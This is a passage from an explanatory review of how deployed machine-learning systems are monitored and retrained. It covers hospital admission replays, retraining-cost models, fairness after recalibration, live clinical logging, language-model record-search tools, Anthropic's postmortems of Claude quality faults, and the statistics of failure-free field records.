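| Share of lifts that succeed | Normal | Noisy sensors | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100.0% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 44.6% |
| Either alarm triggers both responses | 96.8% | 80.6% | 70.1% | 59.4% |
| Each alarm triggers its own response | 99.6% | 94.2% | 84.2% | 80.4% |

With the heavier cube, the system that always applied both responses did worse than a system with no monitor, because it correctly raised an alarm but then kept replacing good sensor readings.

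The results are less directly useful for a real robot because the five new readings came from the simulator's exact state with fresh noise added. A real arm cannot obtain that state, so Kumar and colleagues suggest using a filter instead. They call the sensor score "aleatoric", although it measures distance from normal readings, which is closer to domain uncertainty. When the threshold for the physics score was set on previously recorded data, more than 98% of normal steps exceeded it. After a calibration run of 300 steps with the arm in operation, fewer than 1% did.

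Jaziri and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, different kinds of foreign input can produce exactly the same distribution of any one score, so a single score cannot support this kind of sorting. They instead compute many scores by adding varying amounts of noise to an image, removing it with an image generator, and comparing the results in several ways, such as by texture and by structure. With ImageNet as the familiar collection, a classifier trained on these measurements identified the kind of input correctly in 62% of cases, against 34% for a classifier that used all the standard scores together. With CIFAR-10, the two were almost equal, at about 71%. Both classifiers were trained on examples of every kind, so the test does not show how they would handle a new one.

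### Misses are harder to measure than false alarms

Developers can measure a monitor's false-alarm rate before release because they already have familiar data. They need to keep the data in its original order and run the monitor as often as they will in deployment, but they don't have to guess what will go wrong. Measuring the detection rate requires unfamiliar inputs, which researchers have to choose.

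The choice of test data can decide the result. Jaziri and colleagues' ten detectors looked useful with one set of datasets and mostly useless with another. Outlier exposure looks good on new classes of object but poor on handwritten digits. A traffic-sign monitor can look impressive when tested on house numbers, but a sign half covered by snow is a more likely input and probably much harder to recognise as foreign.

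Benchmarks also set how common foreign inputs are. In Aldomà and colleagues' test, one image in five was foreign. The uncertain images contained a growing share of these foreign images, which showed house numbers, but also many familiar pictures. If only 1 image in 1,000 were foreign, nearly all the images that such a monitor rejected would be familiar.

A fairer test sets the threshold using some kinds of foreign input and measures detection on others. Li and colleagues' extra class shows how much this matters. After training on cups, it worked for bottles but failed for hamsters. Even this test covers only the kinds of input that somebody thought of, and the detection rate for other kinds remains unknown until the system receives them.

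## Simulations and replays of past records: does retraining keep a model up to date?

Past records contain changes that researchers didn't design, such as a pandemic or a new admission policy. In a replay study, researchers train a model on the earliest records, have it predict the next batch and compare the predictions with what happened. They may retrain the model only after this comparison, before moving on to the following batch. They can test several retraining rules on the same records and compare the results.

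Operators have three common ways to decide when to retrain. They can retrain at fixed intervals. They can wait until the model's error rate passes a limit, which requires knowing the correct outputs for recent inputs. Or they can retrain when a drift detector raises an alarm, which requires knowing the correct outputs only if the detector monitors errors.

### Six years of emergency visits

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, used the records of 589,310 emergency visits to a hospital in Perth, Western Australia. Their model estimates a patient's probability of admission from what a nurse records on arrival, such as age, main complaint and urgency. Adding up the probabilities for a day's patients gives a forecast of the beds needed.

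The model was trained on visits from 2016 and 2017, and three versions of it were then tested on each quarter from 2018 to 2023. One version was never retrained, one was retrained every quarter, and one was retrained every half-year. Each retraining used all the records up to that point.

| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.875 | 7.42 |
| Half-yearly | 0.893 | 4.02 |
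| Quarterly | 0.892 | 4.48 |

The paper's abstract swaps the schedules for the last two bed errors. The figures here follow the results table, which agrees with the main text.

Retraining cut the bed error by 40% or more, but retraining quarterly rather than twice a year made no measurable difference. Both versions train on the same records before the first and third quarters of each year, so Williams and colleagues checked whether the quarterly version was more accurate in the second and fourth. The estimated difference was 0.12 beds, well within the margin of error.

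Retraining did not stop the bed error from rising over the six years, even though the retrained models' AUROC improved. One likely reason is that the training set kept growing. By the last retraining in 2023, the most recent quarter made up about 3% of it, so the model was still learning mostly from older admission habits. The share of patients admitted rose from 28.1% in 2022 to 32.5% in 2023, which at about 213 visits a day means about nine more admissions a day. Williams and colleagues suggest testing shorter training windows, which would give recent records more weight.

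### Ten schedules at a children's hospital

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, compared ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none. They used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital between July 2018 and June 2024, with the first year reserved for training. These are seven of the schedules:

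| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Daily bed error |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Half-yearly | 0.840 | 3.53 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Weekly retraining was not significantly better than monthly. Williams and colleagues call the monthly schedule "non-inferior", which is a little stronger than their test supports, because failing to find a difference does not prove there is none. But the observed difference was only 0.16 beds, at a hospital that admits about 38 children a day from its emergency department. Intervals of two months or longer were significantly worse than weekly retraining. A full retraining would take about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so computing time is little reason to retrain less often.

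With weekly retraining, the bed error in the paediatric replay fell from 2.47 in 2019 to 1.78 in 2024, whereas it did not fall at the general hospital. The difference may be because the paediatric replay used a rolling window of records instead of an ever-growing training set, but the hospitals and models also differed.

### Why calibration failed before discrimination

The frozen paediatric model's AUROC fell moderately, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Its bed error rose from 2.73 to 10.6, and the latter figure is more than a quarter of the day's admissions. The model retrained every three years had the same mean AUROC as the model retrained weekly, but more than twice the bed error.

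AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose the model gives three children admission probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, for a total forecast of 1.2 beds. If the hospital then starts admitting children more readily and each child's odds of admission double, the correct probabilities become 0.18, 0.57 and 0.82, for a total of 1.58 beds. The model still ranks the children correctly, but its forecast is about a quarter too low.

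Small errors in the same direction also accumulate when a hospital adds up probabilities to forecast how many beds it needs. With 184 children a day, underestimating each child's probability by an average of less than 6 percentage points leaves the forecast 10.6 beds short.

A general rise in admissions explains only part of the frozen model's error. The admission rate was 1.2 percentage points higher in 2024 than in 2019, or about two beds a day. Most of the shortfall must have come from the model rating later patients as less likely to be admitted than similar records had once indicated. Williams and colleagues found that the relation between admission and several inputs, including triage priority and main complaint, had changed. This change, called concept drift, was strongest from early 2022, when Western Australia had its largest COVID-19 outbreaks.

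In live systems, as in replays, calibration can worsen before AUROC falls much. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed two live hospital systems whose AUROC fell by only 0.01 in their first six months, while their calibration had already clearly worsened. An operator who checks only AUROC may therefore retrain too late for any use that depends on the predicted probabilities.

### Shifts that do little harm

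A model trained on ten-year-old records can sometimes rank patients by risk almost as well as one trained on recent records. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate version of a model on each year of Hong Kong intensive-care records from 2008 to 2017 and tested all ten on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 with the 2008 data, 0.878 with the 2017 data, and highest, at 0.881, with the 2013 data. AUROC does not measure whether the predicted risks were still correct.

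Retraining at every sign of drift would often bring no benefit. At the general hospital in Perth, the stability index for the main complaint exceeded 0.25, the usual threshold for action, in all but one quarter. Yet in 2018 the frozen model did about as well as the retrained ones.

While looking for data to use in a simulation, Dasari (2026, *When to Retrain*) found that 190 of 428 features differed significantly between the earlier and later halves of a set of 590,000 payment transactions. Some of these differences may have been small, because if the test used all the records, a gap of only half a percentage point between the cumulative distributions would have been significant. When Dasari tested a frozen model at several points in time, its performance did not consistently fall.

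Conversely, stable performance is poor evidence that the inputs have not changed, as *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) showed in experiments on hospital X-rays from before and after the arrival of COVID-19.

### Retraining by calendar or by alarm

Dasari compared the three retraining rules in 3,933 simulated runs. In the main experiment, a linear classifier received 10,000 artificial examples, and the relation between input and correct answer began to change halfway through. The change was abrupt, gradual over 1,000 examples, or recurring, with the old and new relations alternating every 1,000 examples. Each rule could use at most 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model came into use after a delay.

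The drift alarm was ADWIN, which compares average errors in the older and newer parts of a recent window. It therefore needed correct answers, as the error limit did. These are the average accuracies after the change began:

| Retraining rule | Abrupt | Gradual | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error above a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| Drift alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
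| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule did best under abrupt and gradual drift, by 9 to 16 points. It came last of the three rules under recurring drift, because a fixed schedule coincides with the switches only by chance, whereas errors rise soon after each switch. The difference under recurring drift was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

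The error limit did badly because it used up most of its retraining budget before the drift began. When new models came into use quickly, it triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the change and none after it. Dasari attributes this to noise, and a short calculation supports that. The limit was 27%, and the normal error rate was about 23.8%. Chance alone moves the error rate by about 3 points in either direction over the rule's window of 200 examples, so roughly one window in seven would exceed the limit even without drift.

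The experiment is therefore better evidence against setting an error limit too close to normal than against error limits in general. Dasari's results support this reading. The simulation did not allow a new retraining while another was in progress, which meant that long delays prevented many wasted retrainings. With these delays, accuracy after an abrupt change rose from 49.3% to 71.7% under the error limit, about as good as under calendar-based retraining.

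The drift alarm, by contrast, triggered only 30% of its allowed retrainings under gradual drift, because errors never rose sharply enough to stand out clearly from earlier ones. Its settings did not suit the fraud data either. Because fraud is rare there, errors were so uneven that false alarms used up all the allowed retrainings before the midpoint in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

The choice of rule made almost no difference when the model also made a small update after every example. Accuracy after the change was between 77.1% and 77.4% with every rule, including no retraining, and was higher than with any rule applied to a model frozen between retrainings. The small updates had already adapted the model by the time a rule triggered retraining. But this approach requires the correct answer right after each prediction, and a large neural network might not adapt as easily as a simple linear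 model.

Retraining on a calendar schedule also had the best average results on records of network traffic and loans, although Dasari added artificial changes to both and tested only three versions of each.

### Replays in which alarms did better

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, reached the opposite conclusion using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks. Their drift detector compares the model's recent predictions with earlier ones, so it works without data on which patients died. In a replay of records from March 2019 to August 2020, updating the model after the detector raised an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals.

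The two results are compatible. Subasri and colleagues had no fixed budget that false alarms could use up, and their replay included the start of the pandemic, a large and sudden change. They also chose the alarm threshold, the amount of recent data and other settings by comparing results, apparently over the same 18 months. This favours the method with more settings to adjust, and a hospital installing an alarm would have to choose those settings in advance.

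Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, tested a retraining alarm that uses only the model's inputs. It estimates how far the distribution of recent inputs has moved from the distribution at the last alarm. Shikhman compared this method with retraining the model at every step. Lower loss is better, and always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

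| Data | Loss, retrained at every step | Loss, retrained on alarm | Retrainings on alarm, as a share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15.0% |
| Share prices | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heart recordings | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

Shikhman describes the first three results as close to those of constant retraining, with only a small fraction of the retrainings. The share-price result is not evidence for the alarm, however, because both models did worse than a coin toss, so there was no useful performance to preserve. The comparison across the four datasets also does not include a fixed schedule with equally few retrainings, so the page-view result may only mean that frequent retraining was unnecessary there.

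On the heart recordings, retraining the model whenever the alarm went off more than doubled the loss. Shikhman attributes this to changes in what distinguishes normal from abnormal heartbeats. An alarm based only on the inputs tends to miss this kind of drift.

### When a retraining is worth its cost

A drift alarm carries no information about what retraining costs. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, include this cost by choosing the schedule with the lowest

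$$C=\alpha R+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t$$

Here R is the number of retrainings over T periods, and eₜ is the error rate of the model in use in period t. The ratio α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong.

Suppose a company makes 1,000 predictions a month, each mistake costs $10, and each retraining costs $9,000. Then α is 0.9, and a retraining that lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points has to keep it that much lower for nine months to pay for itself. If a retraining costs $1,000, α is 0.1 and it pays for itself in one month.

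The future error rates are unknown, so Regol and colleagues forecast them:

1. Test several earlier models on data from later periods and record their error rates.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from when a model was trained, when it is in use, the time between the two and how much the data have shifted.
3. Forecast the total future cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, each as a range of possible values.
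4. Retrain if the 95th percentile of the cost is lower with retraining than without.

The tests used records of Australian electricity prices, among other data. The figures are averages over several trials, and the last column is for a schedule chosen with full knowledge of the future.

| | Forecasting | Drift alarm (ADWIN) | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrainings when α = 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
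| Total cost when α = 0.1 | 2.24 | 2.47 | 1.93 |
| Retrainings when α = 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Total cost when α = 0.9 | 2.69 | 3.27 | 2.68 |

The alarm triggered the same number of retrainings at both prices, which was too few when retraining was cheap and too many when it was expensive. Over a range of prices, forecasting had the lowest cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets. Its advantage was sometimes tiny, such as a cost of 0.1293 against 0.1294 for detecting fake reviews, but it was large for identifying animals in wildlife photographs. Forecasting needs a history of earlier models and labelled data, which a newly released system does not have.

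In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) used 1.35 million loans to weigh the cost of updating a model against its performance. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict default, then tested four rules for updating it on loans issued over the next nine years. They set the cost of retraining at 5 units and the cost of recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities but leaves the ranking of loans essentially unchanged, at 1.

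| Rule | Mean AUROC | Calibration error | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 0.025 | 45 |
| Updates triggered by drift and performance | 0.641 | 0.032 | 12 |

Yearly recalibration achieved almost the same calibration error as yearly retraining for a fifth of the cost, but it did not improve AUROC. A lender who needs accurate default rates for a whole portfolio could therefore save money by recalibrating, while one choosing between applicants would need to retrain.

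The triggered rule led to one retraining and two recalibrations, and achieved about 60% of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining. At the stated prices these updates cost 7 units, so the reported 12 presumably includes the initial training, which was not counted for the other rules. But Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they report its results. A lender in 2010 could not have done that, and a threshold that picks out the best year for retraining in hindsight may fail to do so in the next decade.

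In *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, Valli and Ji (2026) trained a program to update a flight-delay predictor only when the expected benefit justified retraining. It achieved a higher F1 score than retraining on a fixed schedule (0.207 against 0.172), with less than a fifth as many updates. F1 combines the share of delays caught with the share of warnings that were right. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so labelling every flight as late would score 0.298. Because both methods scored below that, the experiment is weak evidence about when to update a model worth using.

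### Does updating keep a model fair?

An update can improve a model's average performance without improving it for every group. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied this using data from 1.74 million operations at hospitals for US military veterans. They trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then tracked the models' performance from 2014 to 2023. One version of each model stayed frozen. The other was recalibrated whenever a drift detector found that its calibration, measured over all patients together, had worsened. This happened two to six times per model over the ten years.

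Updating kept overall calibration stable, but its effects on differences between groups were mixed:

- For readmission, the frozen model's accuracy gap between women and men had widened, and updating brought it back close to its original size.
- For pneumonia, accuracy had fallen more for Black patients than for White patients. Updating raised it for both but did not close the gap.
- The frozen pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men but not for women, so the gap between them had narrowed. Updating helped men more, which left a wider gap than in the frozen model.

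The third result may not be a loss of fairness, since the gap had narrowed only because predictions for men got worse. Davis and colleagues point out that conclusions about fairness can depend on the measure. Over the same period, the frozen pneumonia model's accuracy gap between women and men grew while its calibration gap shrank.

They suggest that the size of the groups helps explain why men gained more, since men accounted for 91% of the operations. Suppose, for example, that a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 12% for men and 8% for women. The combined rate is then 11.6%, so recalibrating for all patients changes every prediction of 10% to 11.6%. The error for men falls from 2 points to 0.4, while the error for women rises from 2 points to 3.6. A drift detector that checks only overall calibration would show only an improvement, so operators need to compare each group's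 results before and after an update.

### What replays leave out

In a replay, a model's predictions cannot affect what happened to patients, although in use they often should. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors act on the prediction and prevent the low blood pressure with fluids and drugs, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

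Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 40%, and treatment prevents half of the expected 40 cases. The observed rate is then 20%, and the gap might exceed an error limit that triggers retraining. The new model would predict a 20% risk for such patients, which is correct only as long as doctors keep treating them as if their risk were 40%. The bed forecasts in Perth are less exposed to this problem because they are meant to help managers plan, not to influence who is admitted.

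A second omission is the delay before labels arrive. Dasari assumed that each correct answer arrives immediately after the prediction. In the loan replay, Rahman and Tabassum retrained on the previous year's loans with their final outcomes, although a borrower may take years to default. A real lender would have had to use older loans or incomplete outcomes. Emergency departments learn much sooner whether they admitted a patient, so monthly retraining is realistic there. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, the wait ranged from one to three days, for a transfer to intensive care, to as long as eight weeks, for a confirmed diagnosis. With an eight-week wait, even weekly retraining could not use cases from the last two months.

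Replays also usually treat a new version as ready and safe once training ends. Dasari's simulation did include a delay, which had a large effect on the schedule. If retraining is due every 500 examples but a new model takes 520 to come into use, every second retraining is skipped, and only about 10 of the 20 budgeted retrainings take place. The same would happen to a hospital that planned monthly retraining but needed five weeks to approve each version.

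A new version can also be worse in a way that the trigger does not measure. When Subasri and colleagues trained their model for too long on recent patients, it lost some of what it had learned from earlier ones. In the veterans' study, updating the readmission model restored its accuracy and calibration but lowered the share of readmissions it caught below the original level. A hospital that relied on the model to select patients for follow-up calls might have preferred the old version.

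*High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI for examining tissue samples, recommends retraining a model only after investigating why its performance has declined. If a new scanner setting caused the decline, for instance, correcting the setting might be easier than retraining the model. The review also recommends that every update have a documented version, a person responsible for approving it and a plan for returning to the previous version.

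## Systems in use: what operators track, what studies find and what rules require

Once a system is in use, its operator can record every input, every output and what people did next, but the correct answers arrive late or take extra work to obtain. Most published studies of live monitoring come from hospitals, and even there *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a 2026 feasibility study, finds only a few reports on monitoring systems in operation.

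### What full logs revealed

In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) designed a standard record for every run of a medical model. It holds the model's version, inputs and output and, where possible, the patient's outcome and the user's feedback on the result. They tried it on four live systems.

An early-warning model in intensive care at the University Hospital of Bern predicts failure of the circulation or breathing. Its log covered 212 admissions over 114 days, and the patients' condition over the following hours showed whether its predictions were right. Among patients whose circulation did fail within eight hours, the model's average risk estimate was 0.18 if their last blood lactate test was less than two hours old, and 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors who order few tests are not worried. Patients with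 old tests may also have looked healthier at the time, but an estimate of 0.01 shortly before circulatory failure is still a miss.

The developers had anticipated this problem, and a test before release found only a minor effect. That test left out moments with missing lactate or blood pressure readings, when the problem is worst.

The log also recorded how doctors responded to the alarms, which replays of old records cannot show. They ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. The alarms may have prompted the tests, whose results then became new inputs to the model. But Noori and colleagues point out that the doctors may have noticed the same deterioration on their own.

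At Mount Sinai in New York, the log contained 2.9 million predictions of whether patients would miss an appointment, and each could be checked as soon as the appointment time had passed. The model predicted that patients would miss 31.7% of evening appointments, but they missed 58.5%. Women's health made up 42% of evening appointments but only 6% of the others, so the error looks like domain mismatch. A check of overall calibration would not have revealed it, because there were only 2,122 evening appointments and the 27-point error shifted the average over all predictions by about 0.02 percentage points. The model also ranked patients less well during severe weather, when its AUROC fell by up to 0.084 from a normal 0.646.

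Users' quick judgments of alerts can also be wrong. In Ho Chi Minh City, doctors judged alerts from a model that monitors tetanus patients through a wearable sensor. For one patient the researchers studied closely, the doctors confirmed eight alerts as signs of severe disease. They dismissed or doubted five others that came in the six hours before the patient reached the most severe stage. An operator who relied on the doctors' first reactions would have counted those five useful warnings as false alarms.

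### Signals that arrive before the outcomes

Kopanitsa followed four unchanged hospital models for 18 to 24 months. The table compares their results before release with those from the seventh month of use onwards. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

| Model predicts | Wait for the true answer | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
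| Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

The wait in the last row applies to patients who had a bad outcome. Nobody can confirm that a patient had none until the 30 days are over.

Two signals were available immediately: the share of expected inputs that were missing when the model ran, and how late the inputs arrived. Counting missing and late inputs takes little effort and requires no labels. In the first two models, the missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. More missing inputs went with worse calibration in all four models, whereas changes in patients' age and other demographics showed little association with it. These are correlations over a fairly small number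 of time periods, so they do not establish that the missing data caused the decline. But the Bern result suggests how it could, since a model can treat the absence of a recent test as information.

### Crashes are easier to count than wrong answers

The Mayo Clinic uses 17 radiology algorithms of its own, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe in *State of the AI* how their team monitors them. Software sends daily alerts about crashes, staff check the number of runs and image properties every week, and a committee requires a full review of each algorithm every year.

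The weekly count fell to zero for two algorithms. In one case, the description attached to certain MRI scans had changed, so the scans no longer reached the algorithm. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned of such problems from radiologists who were waiting for results.

The yearly review found a case of domain mismatch. An algorithm that outlines blood vessels in the head and neck crashed more and more often during 2024. Staff reported the crashes one at a time, and each looked different. When the team analysed them together, it found that many involved a new type of CT scanner, whose images could be larger and have thinner slices than those from the older scanners used in development. The team excluded such images and began developing a new model. Excluding them helped even before the new model was ready, because the algorithm had often run for more than an hour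 on the oversized images before failing, while a specialist could do the work by hand in a median of 44 minutes.

A crash leaves a record, but someone has to notice when an algorithm puts a plausible outline in the wrong place. The clinic keeps human corrections for three of the 17 algorithms, so the team can measure errors against them. For nine others, staff look at the output, but the system does not formally record their judgments.

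### Language models in patient records

At Duke University's hospitals, a language-model system called Scout answers questions about a patient's record and cites the source of each claim. Yeh, Gao and colleagues analysed 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users over 11 months (*Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, 2026). They tracked who used the system, how long it took to answer and what it cost, but did not reassess the quality of its answers after launch. The evidence on quality comes from an earlier randomised trial, in which Scout saved time without losing accuracy, and from a manual check of 187 claims that found no invented content.

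User ratings could fill part of that gap, but few users give them. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, studied a similar system at another academic hospital, where users could click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". Users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. In the later months, about 39% of the rated answers got a thumbs down. Users would have rejected about 39% of all answers if the unrated ones were equally unpopular, but fewer than 1% if nearly all the users who gave no rating were satisfied. We can't tell from the ratings alone which is closer to the truth. Some groups were also overrepresented in the ratings. Nurses rated answers often, while junior doctors used the system a lot but rarely rated it.

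Unell and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, before the system generates an answer, whether the user will reject it. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.719 and performed better when given the user's profession and department as well as the question. Its predictions could help decide which answers need an extra check. But it is not an error detector, because users may reject a correct answer for being too long or accept a wrong one without noticing.

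Canvas Medical makes an agent that turns recorded consultations into entries in a patient's chart. In the company's study, *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) collected only 107 pieces of feedback over about three months. The share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, which they attribute to fixes made in response to earlier comments. This figure doesn't measure how many notes contained errors, and it would also fall if the most annoyed users stopped sending feedback.

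Their controlled tests on 823 cases give little evidence that the fixes worked. Changing the prompts and the output format left the median score at its starting level of 83–84%, and it rose to 95% only with newer underlying language models. Users may still have been right that the system had improved, since the tests did not cover everything they complained about. One complaint was that the agent had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient, and the company changed both the instructions and the speech-recognition supplier to fix that.

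### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. The first began on August 5 and sent 0.8% of the requests for one model to the wrong servers. Users' early complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. On August 29 a routine change misdirected more requests, and in the worst hour the fault affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

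The company's evaluations did not detect the decline. Chance variation can easily hide a small drop in a test score. If a model normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, a fault that makes it fail on 0.8% of the questions lowers its expected score by 0.64 percentage points, but chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially if the user had not reported them.

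Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar case from spring 2026. One of three changes to the company's programming tool was meant to clear the model's old reasoning just once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the tool kept clearing it on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff, and the problem was again discovered through user reports.

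None of these faults was a knowledge gap or a domain mismatch. The users' questions had not changed, so a drift detector monitoring only inputs would have found nothing. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that complaints and serious incidents alone are unlikely to be enough for monitoring generative AI. That seems right, but at Anthropic complaints worked better than the more systematic methods.

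### How many operators monitor at all

The best figures on practice come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey. In 2024, 58.1% of hospitals that used predictive models in their record systems evaluated or monitored all or most of them after installation, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*. Counting hospitals that did so for only some or a few of their models, the share was 79% of 1,587 hospitals. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from 2026, mistakenly treats the 58.1% as the share that monitored any of their models.

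Both figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. About half of the hospitals responded to the survey, and one person answered for each. Respondents could truthfully answer yes whether they had checked a model once after installation or checked it every day. Another 18% did not know whether their hospital monitored its models.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* explains that the question also covered only predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found from 2,203 responses that 77% of US hospitals used generative AI by 2025, more than twice the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recorded consultations, and errors in those notes are harder to count than missed appointments.

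Monitoring looked less established in interviews than in the survey. In Chow, Lee and Wu's *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), ten participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because it was still in early testing. A fairly common monitoring method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. This is compatible with the 58.1% figure, which counts hospitals' statements about their own practice, because a hospital may monitor a product whose maker has no surveillance plan.

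### What a clean record proves

Suppose an operator checks n encounters and finds no failures. If the system fails in a share p of encounters, independently each time, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, an operator needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If there is one failure, the operator needs about 4,740 encounters in total.

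By this rule, the 187 clean claims at Duke show that fewer than 1.6% of Scout's claims, or about 1 in 62, are invented. That limit is too low if several claims came from the same answer, because they would not be independent.

Someone also has to check each encounter. At the hospital that Unell and colleagues studied, 3,000 interactions would produce about 48 ratings. If all 48 were positive, the upper limit on the rejection rate would be about 6%, and that limit would hold only if the users who rate answers were typical of the rest.

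The problem is worse when a system replaces the person who would have noticed its errors. Some developers want AI to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals could then no longer compare the AI's reports with a radiologist's, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample. If they re-read 5% of the X-rays the AI reported as normal, it would have to report 60,000 as normal before they had checked 3,000.

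A clean record also puts an upper limit only on the average failure rate over the situations that occurred. If it snows in 1 encounter in 1,000, a car with 3,000 clean encounters has had about three in snow. For three clean encounters, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the failure rate in snow. The car could fail in more than half of all snowy encounters and still have an overall failure rate below 1 in 1,000. An ordinary field record therefore gives the least information about the rare situations where domain mismatch is most likely. Operators can learn more by counting snowy encounters separately and driving more in snow, for the same reason that Young's probes from an unseen region were so much more useful than ordinary samples.

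### Why an update weakens the record

After an update, the clean encounters belong to a version that is no longer in use. They still count for something if the new version mostly behaves like the old one. Suppose the two give different outputs in a share δ of encounters. The new version can only fail in new ways where its output differs, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + \delta$$

With 3,000 clean encounters and outputs that differ in 2% of cases, the limit rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The operator can bring it down again by checking the cases that differ. If 150 of these contain no failure, the failure rate among them is below about 2%, which adds only 0.04 points to the overall limit. (Each of the two limits holds at 95% confidence, so confidence in their sum is somewhat lower.)

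This works well for a classifier that an operator can run on stored images. It works less well for a car, because a different action changes the inputs that follow, and badly for a language model, because an update may change the wording of every answer. Even a small edit can affect performance. In April 2026 Anthropic added a brief instruction limiting the length of its programming tool's messages. Several weeks of tests had shown no decline, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop.

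Some updates don't change the model itself. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced the option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. The accuracy results from the 2025 trial may still hold for most questions, but it isn't clear that they do for a question about an operation ten years ago. Conditions can also change while the system stays the same, as when Mayo got new scanners. A failure-free record on the old scanners would not have shown how well the system would work on the new ones.

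### How safety engineers use field records

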